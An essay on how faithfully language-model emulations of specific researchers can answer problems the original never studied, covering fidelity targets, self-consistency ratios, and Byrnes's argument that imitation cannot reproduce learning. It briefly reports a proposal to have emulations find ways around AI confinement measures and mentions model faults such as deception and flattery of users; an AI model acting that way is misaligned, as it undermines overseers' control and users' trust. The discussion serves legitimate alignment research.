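# How faithfully an emulated researcher handles problems the original never worked on

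## Emulated researchers and why new problems are the hard case

An emulated researcher is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to produce the research thinking of one particular scientist or philosopher. We call that person the original, and the writings, talks and recorded decisions that go into the model the original's demonstrated work. Looser versions already exist outside research. *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. He used it first for drafts and later let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it. An executive's double can be useful just by repeating positions the executive already holds, but emulating a researcher is harder because research is mostly about questions the researcher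 has not yet answered.

A hypothetical decision theorist has spent twenty years on how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Her demonstrated work consists of forty papers, a book and some recorded seminars, none of which touch on training neural networks. A group concerned with AI safety builds an emulation of her and gives it the machine learning problem of how to train a strong model well when the only available teacher is a weaker model. This is an unseen problem for her, meaning that her demonstrated work contains no attempt at it and no stated view on it.

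### How a language model comes to write as one person

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train on a huge body of text only to predict the next piece of a document. Given the first half of a paragraph from the decision theorist's book, a base model will produce a plausible second half. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that this narrow task teaches a model so much because it needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches. They call the characters that a language model learns to simulate in this way personas.

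Post-training then turns the base model into a product. A base model given only a question may well continue with a second question, as if writing a list of exam questions. Developers therefore train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one of the model's many personas, and say that people who use an AI assistant mostly interact with that character. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, asking a post-trained model to write as the decision theorist means asking for a different character from the one its developers worked to refine.

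There are three common ways to make a model emulate the original researcher. The simplest is to put the person's writings into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. *DeepConnect* (2026), a tool for people seeking collaborators in other disciplines, does this on a small scale. It gives the model GPT-5.1 a researcher's name, fields and the abstracts of all their publications, so that a user can rehearse questions before writing to the real person. The paper expresses this as P(R | Q, C), the probability of a response R given a question Q and a context C. Information about the original enters only through C, and everything else in the answer comes from the model. Alexey Turchin's *Sideloading* uses the same method with very large prompts.

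The limit here is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A window of one million tokens holds very roughly 1,300 pages, so the decision theorist's book and a good share of her papers would fit.

Builders with more text than that use retrieval. For each question, software searches the collection and puts only the relevant passages in the prompt. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a working example from early 2026. Kiriluk was a Russian computational scientist who died in 2022. The builder gathered about 4,000 pages of his correspondence, his scientific publications and his family's memories, about three million tokens, and the system sends up to a million tokens of relevant material to Google's Gemini for each reply. One close friend found the style, slang and interests highly accurate,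 but the emulation needed manual correction every day and kept returning to the doctoral thesis Kiriluk had left unfinished. Retrieval is particularly weak on unseen problems because it can only fetch text that is already in the collection. A search of the decision theorist's papers for "weak teacher" will return little of use, or passages that happen to share some vocabulary.

The third way is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on the person's writings, so that the model's parameters hold the person's habits and the prompt doesn't have to. The range of material a model has trained on is called its training distribution, and models tend to do best on new cases that resemble it. In one test from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, models learned to judge solutions to programming problems of easy to medium difficulty, then faced both new problems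 of that sort and much harder ones from outside the training distribution. For a model fine-tuned on the decision theorist's writings, a new puzzle about prediction and choice lies inside the distribution of those writings, while the training of neural networks lies well outside it, though the underlying model has trained on a great deal of other people's writing about the subject.

### Why people want digital researchers

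*Project “MIRI as a Service”* is an early and very plain statement of the hope. It had appeared by March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing the risks of advanced AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The post suggests that, ideally, one would upload the minds of MIRI's researchers, with their consent, and run thousands of sped-up copies. Since nobody can do that, it offers a "poor-man's version", which would fine-tune the smartest available language model on everything a person has ever written, and repeat this whenever a better model comes out. Users could then ask the resulting model to find ways around a set of confinement measures, or to explain how somebody's "surprisingly simple solution to alignment" might go terribly wrong.

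From one round of the plan to the next, the writings stay the same and only the model improves. A better model might infer more about how the person thinks from the same pages, or it might just supply more competence of its own under the person's name. The proposal includes no way to tell which has happened. Its sample prompt also describes a type of person that many people fit, rather than an individual. It asks for the world's top alignment expert, someone with a security background who thinks that MIRI's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are right about the danger.

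Two of the replies were short but useful. One proposed putting the same questions to the emulation and the researcher and measuring how much their answers differ. The other remarked that a FAQ is the lower-tech version. This is fair, because where a researcher has already answered a question, a good index to the answers is enough, and there is no risk of a model garbling them.

In 2025 another LessWrong post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked why nobody had carried out something like this plan. Its author thought the technical part had become relatively easy, requiring only a top model, the person's writings and a clever prompt. This could produce teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, or a digital Yudkowsky running millions of tests against each new AI system. As a partial answer, the author said in the discussion that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then about six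 months old, was in their experience the first model that could sometimes think like a given person, while earlier ones had only imitated the style. The author was already running a digital replica of themselves, based on eight megabytes of text, which criticised ideas, moderated a group chat and helped to design its own software. This is one enthusiast's assessment of a self-made copy, with no blind comparison to support it. Even so, the author expected no "genius-level insights" in 2025, only the automation of routine work such as evaluating models.

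Others in the thread doubted that a good replica is easy to make. One argued that a model fine-tuned to speak like a particular person would still have the usual faults of language models. It would invent facts to fill gaps, lose track of the discussion, and fail to learn from experience, so it would be about as poor at alignment research as any other model of the time. Another participant had often asked models to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky would, and found that the comments lacked the unusual insight he often brings. This participant suspected that a thousand pages of Yudkowsky's unedited thoughts might make the imitation much better, but he would have to write them.

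The first complaint is about the model as a worker, and better models could answer it without becoming any more like Yudkowsky. The second is about fidelity, or how closely the output matches what the original would produce or judge. Some problems fall between the two, and the Kiriluk system had one of them. When people told an early version that one of his articles had come out months before, it agreed, but its replies in later conversations again said that he should finish the article, because the file of his writings had not changed. To fix this, the software now updates a list of current facts after every conversation and loads it before everything else. This fixes stale facts, but it is much less clear that a list of facts could hold what a researcher gets from three weeks of failed attempts, which is often a changed sense of where to look.

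### Automated researchers that emulate nobody

The complaint about models as workers has aged quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the results of Wen and colleagues, who had set nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a real research problem. Nobody asked the copies to be anyone in particular. Each had a workspace, a way to submit results for scoring and a forum for sharing findings with the others. The problem was the one that the decision theorist's emulation faces, and researchers call it weak-to-strong supervision. Its measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

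PGR = (strong model's score after weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47), but gave no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

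Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went on to have agents work on ten common faults of language models, including deception and flattery of the user. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. On all seven faults for which there were human ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods each time. More directly relevant to emulation, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

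If a real researcher's idea adds nothing measurable as a starting point, we shouldn't expect an imitation of that researcher to add more, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain from emulating a person. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that current models may lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, but agents may be able to make up for it by running many cheap experiments.

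But volume can replace taste only when the agents can use a score to tell, quickly and reliably, which of their hundred attempts were any good. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a problem with that property, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. There is no equivalent of PGR for judging whether weak-to-strong supervision is the right stand-in for humans overseeing smarter machines, or whether a clever result rests on a confused definition. On such questions, a research group wants human judgment, usually from particular people.

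An emulation is supposed to add a known person's judgment. The Manifund funding request *Sideloading creating human mind model to automatically evaluate AI decisions*, whose author has built two such copies of consenting people, counts the judgment of senior alignment researchers among the field's scarcest resources, one it loses whenever one of them dies or changes career. An emulation could review drafts in bulk, attack proposals, and answer what a given researcher would say. The decision theorist's colleagues remember which of her objections turned out to be right and which fashionable ideas she ignored, so they would give weight to her opinion of a new proposal before they could check it themselves. A memo from the emulation deserves the same weight only if she would have written something close to it.

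### Where the demonstrated work gives out

The formula from *DeepConnect* helps show why new problems are hard. If the decision theorist has published on question Q, the context C rules out most possible answers, and a capable model is unlikely to go wrong. If Q is about weak teachers and strong students, C rules out far less. Her habits of argument still have some influence, but as P(R | Q, C) approaches P(R | Q), the emulation's answer approaches the one the same model would give without her in the prompt. The funding request concedes that on unfamiliar ground a copy may revert to what the base model would have produced. According to the same request, nobody has measured how often such a copy's verdict on a new case matches the person's own.

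*麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (Huxiu, 2026) describes a study in which a team from MIT and other institutions interviewed 54 members of the public about subjects such as universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, and had language models predict their answers. The best accuracy was 77.56% for the views people currently held, and 68.61% for their answers in hypothetical situations that were new to the model. When the participants answered again after two weeks, their answers matched their earlier ones 85.66% of the time. Interviews raised one model's accuracy on new situations from 39.83% to 63.11%. Longer interviews did not reliably help further, and another model's accuracy fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as the rounds went on. GPT-4o correctly predicted only 49.36% of the time whether a person's view on healthcare would shift at all.

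Those percentages should not be applied to researchers, because a survey answer is much smaller than a line of research and a productive scholar leaves far more text than an interview does. The drop from familiar to new questions seems likely to carry over, though, and it could well be steeper, because the decision theorist's emulation has to move into another field, while a new healthcare question is still about healthcare. The emulation may also bring unsuitable methods with it. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), which treats published papers as a record of how their author thinks, found that models seem to copy specific methods from the author's earlier work. The emulation might recast the weak teacher as a predictor and draw up a table of payoffs, where the decision theorist herself would have spent a month reading about neural networks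 first.

A cautious builder could have the emulation decline such questions. *DeepConnect* does this by instructing its model to acknowledge topics outside a researcher's documented expertise, which is sensible in a tool for preparing a first conversation. The same rule would reduce an emulated researcher to something close to the FAQ. The decision theorist's colleagues can already look up what she thinks about prediction and choice, and check an emulation's account against her book. They built the emulation for the memo on weak teachers, and they have no existing work of hers to check that memo against.

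## What counts as a faithful answer to a question the person never faced

To check the memo on weak teachers, the decision theorist's colleagues have to decide what it should match. The obvious choice is her present answer, which is what she would say if they asked her today. But she might answer differently next Thursday, so they could use the spread of her answers, meaning the range of replies she might give on different days and how likely each one is. They could also use the implied answer, which is what her forty papers and her book commit her to, regardless of what she would say. Or they could use her considered answer, the one she would endorse after reading the relevant papers and hearing the best objections.

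These targets mostly agree on familiar questions, so nobody has to choose between them. If someone asks her whether an agent should take account of being predicted, each of them implies roughly the answer she has been giving for twenty years. But the targets can disagree even for a philosopher whose views are famous and well documented.

### Could a robot have beliefs?

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) looks back at a model that he and others fine-tuned on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They had asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether a human being differs in some important way from a chess machine, to which people ascribe beliefs as a convenient fiction.

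The model answered yes and added that some existing robots already have beliefs, citing Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, whose machines were acquiring fairly sophisticated abilities in simplified environments. Dennett answered no, writing that we have built "digital boxes of truths" that can generate more truths, but that they have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on them. He said the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". When 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer out of five, 11 chose this answer from the model and 5 chose Dennett's.

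The experts had good reason to be misled. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was perhaps best known for the view that having beliefs is just being predictable on the assumption that you have beliefs and desires and act rationally on them. The practical way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes the queen is under threat, so by Dennett's standard it has beliefs. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but his writings from that period are a small part of his work.

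If the target is the present answer, Dennett's reply was the faithful one because he gave it, and the model got the question wrong, regardless of the votes.

If the target is the implied answer, the model has the better claim, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Eleven of 25 votes is less than half. The experts were also guessing which answer Dennett had written, which differs slightly from judging what his work implies, and a mention of Brooks, one of his favourite examples, could have won votes by sounding familiar. The implied answer also depends on how much weight Dennett's late work gets, and with enough weight on his last years it might be no. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed giving recent writings more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that too much weight on a small set of texts can give strange or unstable results.

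An earlier report on the project, *How far can we get in creating a digital replica* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), shows four answers from a Dennett model asked what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Two leaned towards yes and two towards no. Such a split would suggest real indecision in a person, but the model's answers vary partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely words. The split is therefore no evidence about whether Dennett was undecided. Dennett answered only once, so nobody can say which of the model's answers was faithful to the range of answers he might have given.

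An emulation can also vary too little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) discusses "digital twins", models prompted with up to 500 of a person's own survey answers. A few facts from someone's profile predicted the twin's answers better than they predicted the person's. People give answers that don't fit their profile, and the twins did so less often. The paper recommends that simulations reproduce the variation observed in people, including how stable each person's answers are over time, and warns against simply adding random noise. Dennett's "no" was an answer that didn't fit his profile, and a model that always gave his typical answer would not have given it.

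The considered answer is the hardest to settle. Schwitzgebel reports Aaron Zimmerman's suggestion that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, in which case his "no" was itself a considered answer. Schwitzgebel finds this plausible, and adds that by 2023 Dennett might have required a believer to be able to learn by testing hypotheses, a condition his 1987 view lacked. But a later view is not always a more considered one, and Dennett's reply was only a short paragraph, which he might have qualified on rereading. Neither he nor the model can be asked now, since Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, note that Dennett has died and that the builders deleted the model, as they had agreed with him.

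### When the person is alive to object

Dennett had written about machine belief for decades, so the robot question was not an unseen problem. The targets diverged partly because he had written so much over so long. On an unseen problem, the researcher's past work may imply no answer at all. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to survey questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the remaining half, the interviews implied no answer to match, although the participants could give one.

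When the original is long dead, the implied answer is the only one available. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* describes LucretiusGPT, which Kelly Truelove trained on the writings of the ancient philosopher Lucretius. Truelove asked it which position Epicurus would have favoured on modern puzzles such as the "experience machine", a hypothetical device that gives its user any experiences they like. Epicurus died about two centuries before Lucretius wrote, so even the implied answer here is based on a follower's writings.

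If the original is still alive, they can read the emulation's answer and say where they disagree. The philosopher Peter Singer has a public chatbot, Peter Singer AI, which Sankalpa Ghose built from his writings and interviews. In Ghose, Häyry and Singer (2025), *Sentience and Beyond*, the philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed it about a millimetre-long roundworm that meets some criteria for sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Häyry asked whether scientists should, as a precaution, stop experimenting on the worm or at least face strict ethical scrutiny. The chatbot endorsed scrutiny and appealed to the precautionary principle. When Singer read the exchange, he found nothing really wrong, but the appeal to precaution puzzled him. He thinks a utilitarian should treat the principle only as a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster. He would also have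 said more clearly that a creature with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain.

Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, asks whether the chatbot might be right about where Singer's published work points. A philosopher rereading their own earlier books is also only interpreting them. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replies that he can always say that his past writings suggest a different answer, admit he was mistaken, and give his reasons. Others are free to reject those reasons and prefer the chatbot's answer.

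I think Singer has the stronger argument, at least when the original is still alive. He accepts that his work can imply an answer different from his own, and he treats that answer as something to argue with. This chatbot is also poor evidence of what his work implies. Ghose (2025), in *Is that what I think like?*, says he designed it to be friendly at all times, and describes it as a portrait. When it gives way to Häyry, that may be because it was instructed to be friendly rather than because of anything in Singer's books.

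### Does novelty cost fidelity?

Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a digital replica of him, argues that such replicas face a trade-off between faithfulness and novelty. As Schwitzgebel reports the argument, a perfectly faithful replica could only quote existing text, while one with too much novelty becomes random or generic and loses what is distinctive about the thinker. Sharma compares this to an app that recommends restaurants. People want somewhere new that resembles what they like, rather than their usual places every time or a random pick, and the app could let them adjust the novelty.

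Fidelity here means closeness to the existing writings, so it unavoidably trades off against novelty, since every new sentence moves away from them. The trade-off doesn't hold if fidelity means matching what the person would say. The decision theorist never worked on weak teachers, so she would have to write something new if asked about them. An emulation that replied with quotations from her book would be a poor match for both the answer she would give now and the one she would give after careful thought.

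The Dennett project offers a little evidence that making a model's answers less random does not make them more like Dennett's. When Strasser and colleagues lowered the model's temperature from the default of 0.7 to 0.4 or 0.25, its answers varied less, but they also seemed to become bland and evasive more often, with openings such as "There is no easy answer to this question". This was informal testing of an old model, and temperature is only a rough stand-in for what Sharma means by novelty.

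Sharma is partly right. The further a question is from the demonstrated work, the less evidence there is to rule out wrong answers, so an emulation that ventures further will probably make more errors about the person. A builder for whom such errors would be serious has reason to keep it close to the texts. But this is a trade-off between usefulness and risk. Each original researcher also has a characteristic degree of novelty, and an emulation can show too little of it as well as too much. If the decision theorist tends to abandon her own framework when it stops working, a cautious emulation that applies it to everything will be less like her.

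### Measuring against the person's own consistency

No emulation should have to match a person more closely than the person matches themselves. This suggests a measure:

Fidelity = agreement between the emulation and the person ÷ agreement between the person and the same person asked again later

Suppose the decision theorist marks 100 short research proposals as worth pursuing or not. The emulation agrees with her on 68. Two weeks later she marks them again, without her notes, and gives the same verdict as before on 80. The emulation's fidelity is 68% ÷ 80%, or 85%.

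The well-known figure of 85% for survey answers comes from the first version of the study by Park and colleagues, in 2024. Models that had the interview transcripts matched people's answers 68.85% of the time, and people matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 81.25% of the time. The 85% is the ratio of these two rates. In the November 2026 revision, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the rates are 69.4% and 79.5%, a ratio of 87%. Adding the person's other survey answers to the interview raises the ratio to 92%.

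The same study shows why a high ratio can mislead. A model given only people's demographic details, such as age and sex, agreed with them 60.4% of the time, and dividing that by 79.5% gives 76%. A model can therefore get much of the score from a few facts that each person shares with many others. It also helps to publish both numbers along with the ratio. If the decision theorist agreed with herself on only 50 proposals out of 100, an emulation that matched her on 45 would score 90%, but nobody should rely on its verdicts.

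The ratio can also go above 100%, because a steady emulation can predict a variable person better than that person's own earlier answers do. Suppose she answers yes to a yes-or-no question nine days out of ten, with each day independent of the others. The chance that two of her answers agree is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An emulation that always says yes agrees with her 90% of the time, for a ratio of about 110%. One that says yes nine times out of ten gets exactly 100%. The steady emulation better predicts her present answer, but only the varying one reproduces how often she says yes and no.

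The interval matters too. Park and colleagues chose two weeks because few attitudes should change in that time. If they had waited two years, people would probably have agreed with themselves less, and the same model would have looked better by comparison. A researcher's views are supposed to change with the work, so over a long interval real progress would count as inconsistency.

The bigger difficulty with research is that nobody can approach the same problem fresh twice. Once the decision theorist has spent a month on weak teachers, she will start a second month on the problem with what she learned in the first. Her colleagues could measure her consistency on short verdicts, as in the example, or on pairs of similar problems. But for a full memo they could only roughly estimate the denominator, and they would also need someone to judge whether two memos agree.

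### Mistakes, refusals and changes of mind

Survey participants have to pick an answer to each question. Researchers get things wrong, turn problems down and ask for help, and it is not always clear what a faithful emulation should do in these cases.

A mistake the decision theorist would have made could be a slip or a blind spot. She would probably not repeat a slip such as a dropped minus sign the next week, and she would correct it once she saw it. It belongs in her spread of possible answers as an unlikely outcome, but not in her considered answer. A blind spot, such as a tendency to see every problem as a contest between an agent and a predictor, may survive any amount of reflection, and an emulation without it would be less faithful even if its memo were better. Her colleagues would presumably like the slips removed, but they should be more careful about removing the blind spot, since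 the same habit may be behind the objections of hers that turned out to be right.

Models may make people's behavior look more orderly than it is. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. The simulated players made choices closer to the most profitable ones than the real players did, though earning less out of generosity is hardly a mistake. Giving the model the participants' interviews and survey answers did not reduce the difference, which shows that a detailed account of someone's views need not reveal how they will act. A researcher's essays on method may be a similarly poor guide to what the researcher does when a proof fails, although choices about money are very different from choices about research.

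She might also decline the problem because it isn't her field or because she thinks the question is badly posed, and a refusal would then be the faithful present answer. An emulation has little evidence of what she would refuse, since researchers publish the work they did and rarely record what they turned down. The Dennett model had a milder form of this difficulty. On the question about phenomenal consciousness, Strasser and colleagues point out that a good answer could have accepted that AI consciousness is possible in principle while objecting to the phrase itself, which Dennett thought misleading. None of the model's four answers did this. If her colleagues still want a memo, they can ask what she would write if she agreed to spend a month on the problem. That is a legitimate target, but the memo should state the condition.

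She might ask a machine learning colleague. The emulation can faithfully name the person she would ask and draft the question. If it then invents the reply, the rest of the memo depends on an imitation of someone nobody set out to emulate, so it should stop there or send the question to the real colleague. How she answers also depends on who is asking. Singer says that he expresses himself more strongly to a colleague than to a high school student, almost without noticing. In a fair comparison, the original and the emulation would therefore have the same information about who is asking.

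Finally, the original researcher might have changed her mind halfway through the problem. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot of a person's output over time, or an average of it, and either will tend to give the view she started with. Schwitzgebel speculates that the Dennett model might have reached Dennett's later scepticism by itself if it had been able to develop, and to build and use its own tools for thinking. But a matching conclusion isn't enough. An emulation could abandon an idea in the second week because it lost track of the argument, while she would have abandoned it because of a counterexample. They would agree about that idea but could easily disagree about the next one. In a long piece of research, the emulation should change course for the kinds of reason that would change her mind.

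### Faithful answers can be wrong

An emulation could be faithful to Dennett even if he was wrong about whether robots can have beliefs, either in 1987 or at the end of his life. Similarly, someone may have good arguments for preferring the Singer chatbot's view of roundworms to Singer's own, but those arguments don't show how well the chatbot represents him.

The difference matters most when the builders move the decision theorist's emulation to a stronger model and its memo on weak teachers improves. The stronger model may have produced a better argument that she would reject. If so, her colleagues should judge the argument on its merits and give it no extra credit for her record.

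Fidelity and correctness are hardest to distinguish when the target is the considered answer, because reflection removes mistakes. With unlimited time and perfect critics, the decision theorist might correct all her errors, and so might everyone else in her field. They would then all have the same considered answer to any question that has a right answer, and there would be no point in emulating her in particular. The target only makes sense if the builders specify how much reflection they mean. For the memo on weak teachers, a month with the main papers and two critics she chose would be a reasonable limit.

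## Whether an imitator can learn a new subject as the person would

A month of reading the main papers would change how the decision theorist thinks about the subject. In the first week she might see every training run as a game between teacher and student. By the fourth she would probably have a sense of which of a weak teacher's errors a strong model copies and which it ignores, and some of her early notes would seem naive to her. Her colleagues want the memo she would write at the end of that month, but her forty papers and book are finished work and show very little of how she learns.

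Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model trained to imitate people cannot follow this kind of change. He warned readers not to conclude from this that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

### Why Byrnes thinks imitation gives only a snapshot

Byrnes starts from the claim that new research needs new concepts. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge, which includes developing new ways of thinking about a subject. He says that a population of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with new fields of science and new schools of philosophy. Anything meant to replace them has to be able to do the same.

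People form new concepts through lasting changes in the brain. In Byrnes's example, no system of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

A language model in ordinary use has nothing equivalent. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the developers then freeze them. After that, only the context changes.

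Byrnes doubts that a model can learn how to learn by imitating another learner. He considers a program that teaches itself the video game Breakout, improving over a million rounds of practice. A second model trains on the record of that practice until it can predict the program's next move, and then its weights are fixed. Byrnes expects this imitator to play about as well as the program did in that record. He doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies the program never used, even if all those moves fit in its context.

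Byrnes's reason is that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would eventually find the learning program itself and run it. A real imitator can only find the closest match among the things a frozen network can compute. In practice, he argues, the only way to know where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning program rather than imitating it. He accepts that a model can reproduce a few such steps within its context, perhaps enough to match what people learn in a minute.

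Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person called Joe. He thinks language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to follow him through years of building a field that doesn't exist yet.

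So the decision theorist's emulation has a better chance than one might expect. Other people have written a lot about neural networks, so the underlying model already has the concepts she would need to learn, and it can try to predict her views at the end of the month without simulating her study. But it has no record of her entering a new field, so it may be able to predict what somebody would believe after finishing the reading list but not what she would.

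### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes's argument also requires that the context can't make up for fixed weights, which he supports with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model without any exposure to linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, either by using only text from before the subject existed or by removing everything that mentions or depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer, so it has to build on their ideas. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

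The concepts are hard to learn because they depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a given matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, so understanding eigenvectors requires knowing how a matrix multiplies a vector. To someone who knows none of the terms, almost any sentence in the textbook connects one meaningless word to another.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the input passes once through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out. A model trained on linear algebra recognises "matrix" in its early layers. The model in the thought experiment, which had no such training, would have to work out matrices, then multiplication, then eigenvectors, all within a single pass. Its weights don't change between tokens, so it would have to do the same work again for the next one.

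A human student with the same books would also be lost at first, but after some weeks the sentences would begin to make sense because her brain had changed. Byrnes adds that if she could send her finished notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't help much, since a textbook is already a set of notes from someone who understands the subject. For the same reason, he thinks it wouldn't help to give the model the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices.

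If Byrnes is right, adding a researcher's notebooks could not help her emulation form concepts that are missing from its weights, so it might still not learn a new subject as she would. The notebooks might improve its fidelity in subjects the model already knows, since they would show what she notices first and how long she sticks with a failing idea.

Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment, for which models trained only on old text would be a natural starting point. His indirect evidence is that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models tend to fail in unusual private software projects full of complications that appear nowhere on the internet. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. Earlier work had found that models can form an internal picture of an unfamiliar pattern from examples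 in the prompt. The new experiments tested whether models can then use that picture, and even the best reasoning models available could not do so reliably. This supports Byrnes only to a degree, because an artificial pattern comes without a textbook to explain it, and the experiments predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### Notes, familiar ideas and changing weights

One commenter objected that a model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass, because it can write its reasoning down and read it back. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layer steps in sequence. It might slowly work out that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, write a clear sentence saying so, and then use that sentence in later reasoning. Developers could also train it to write explanations that work especially well for it, and to try another when one doesn't help.

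Byrnes replied that the model's notes are no more useful than additional textbook text. The books in the prompt presumably already say that a matrix transforms vectors, and if reading that sentence didn't help the model, writing it again won't. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors, within one pass, to a model that had never seen any linear algebra. The commenter still thought such a text might exist for some near-future model, though less confidently than before.

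Byrnes claims more than his evidence supports. He has good reason to expect the process to be inefficient, because whatever the model works out in its upper layers has to be written in words before its lower layers can use it. But it doesn't follow that no explanation could be good enough, and only an experiment could show how much an explanation can shorten the work.

The same commenter also questioned whether research needs so many new concepts, since AI researchers may be able to make plenty of progress using well-developed ideas from statistics and machine learning. Byrnes seems to accept much of this. When someone else pointed out that models can do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, he answered that this needn't involve any learning. A person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining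 what they already knew. His argument therefore applies much less to a memo that combines known ideas about weak teachers than to a new theory of what teaching is.

Others pointed out that weights don't have to stay fixed. One cited Doc-to-LoRA, released by Sakana AI in February 2026, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of additional weights. Byrnes didn't think this was the open-ended learning he had in mind. He also noted that if a separate procedure updates the weights, the learning comes from that procedure, not from imitation.

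*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with such updates, in which changes to a model's weights stand in for material in its prompt. In one test, a model given only the problem solved 40.8% of new problems before the change and 59.1% after it. But the unchanged model solved 59.0% when the prompt included a short trigger phrase, and 67.4% when it included sixteen worked solutions. The update therefore helped about as much as the trigger phrase, which is useful but far from learning a new field.

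Even if a model could learn a new field, it might not learn it as the person would. A month of study changes the decision theorist according to how her mind works, including what bores her and which mistakes she remembers, while an emulation that updated its weights would change according to its developers' procedure. It could master the subject and end up with views she would never have reached.

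### Imitating a person for 1,000 years

Byrnes had already argued about this with Cole Wyeth, who developed a proposal called "adversarially robust augmentation and distillation" with Abram Demski. In this plan, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under rules meant to make bad advice harmless. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the adviser working together, and that model takes the person's place in the next round. The plan depends on imitation preserving whatever makes the person a capable thinker, and Byrnes objected that imitation would not preserve the ability to learn.

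To make the disagreement concrete, Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose developers stop AlphaZero when it reaches a chess rating of 2,500 Elo, about grandmaster level, and train an ordinary language-model network on the complete record of its improvement from zero. Byrnes asked whether the network could then continue improving to a superhuman 3,500 without further changes to its weights. He was sure it could not. Wyeth at first agreed, but when Byrnes explained that he meant future imitators too, Wyeth said it would work if the imitator could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero does.

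Byrnes also warned about combining imitation with training for a score. If a program learns the game Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then continues to train for the highest score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Similarly, an emulation that starts with the decision theorist's habits and is then trained to score well on research results could lose any habit that doesn't raise its score, including the ones her colleagues built it to keep.

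When the two discussed this again after Byrnes's March post, Wyeth suggested that developers could use imitation to find a person's own way of learning, which the model would then run with real changes to its weights. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle if developers could describe a family of learning methods that included the human one. But he questioned why they would then need advisers and repeated rounds, since they could make one imitation of Joe and run a million copies at 100 times normal speed.

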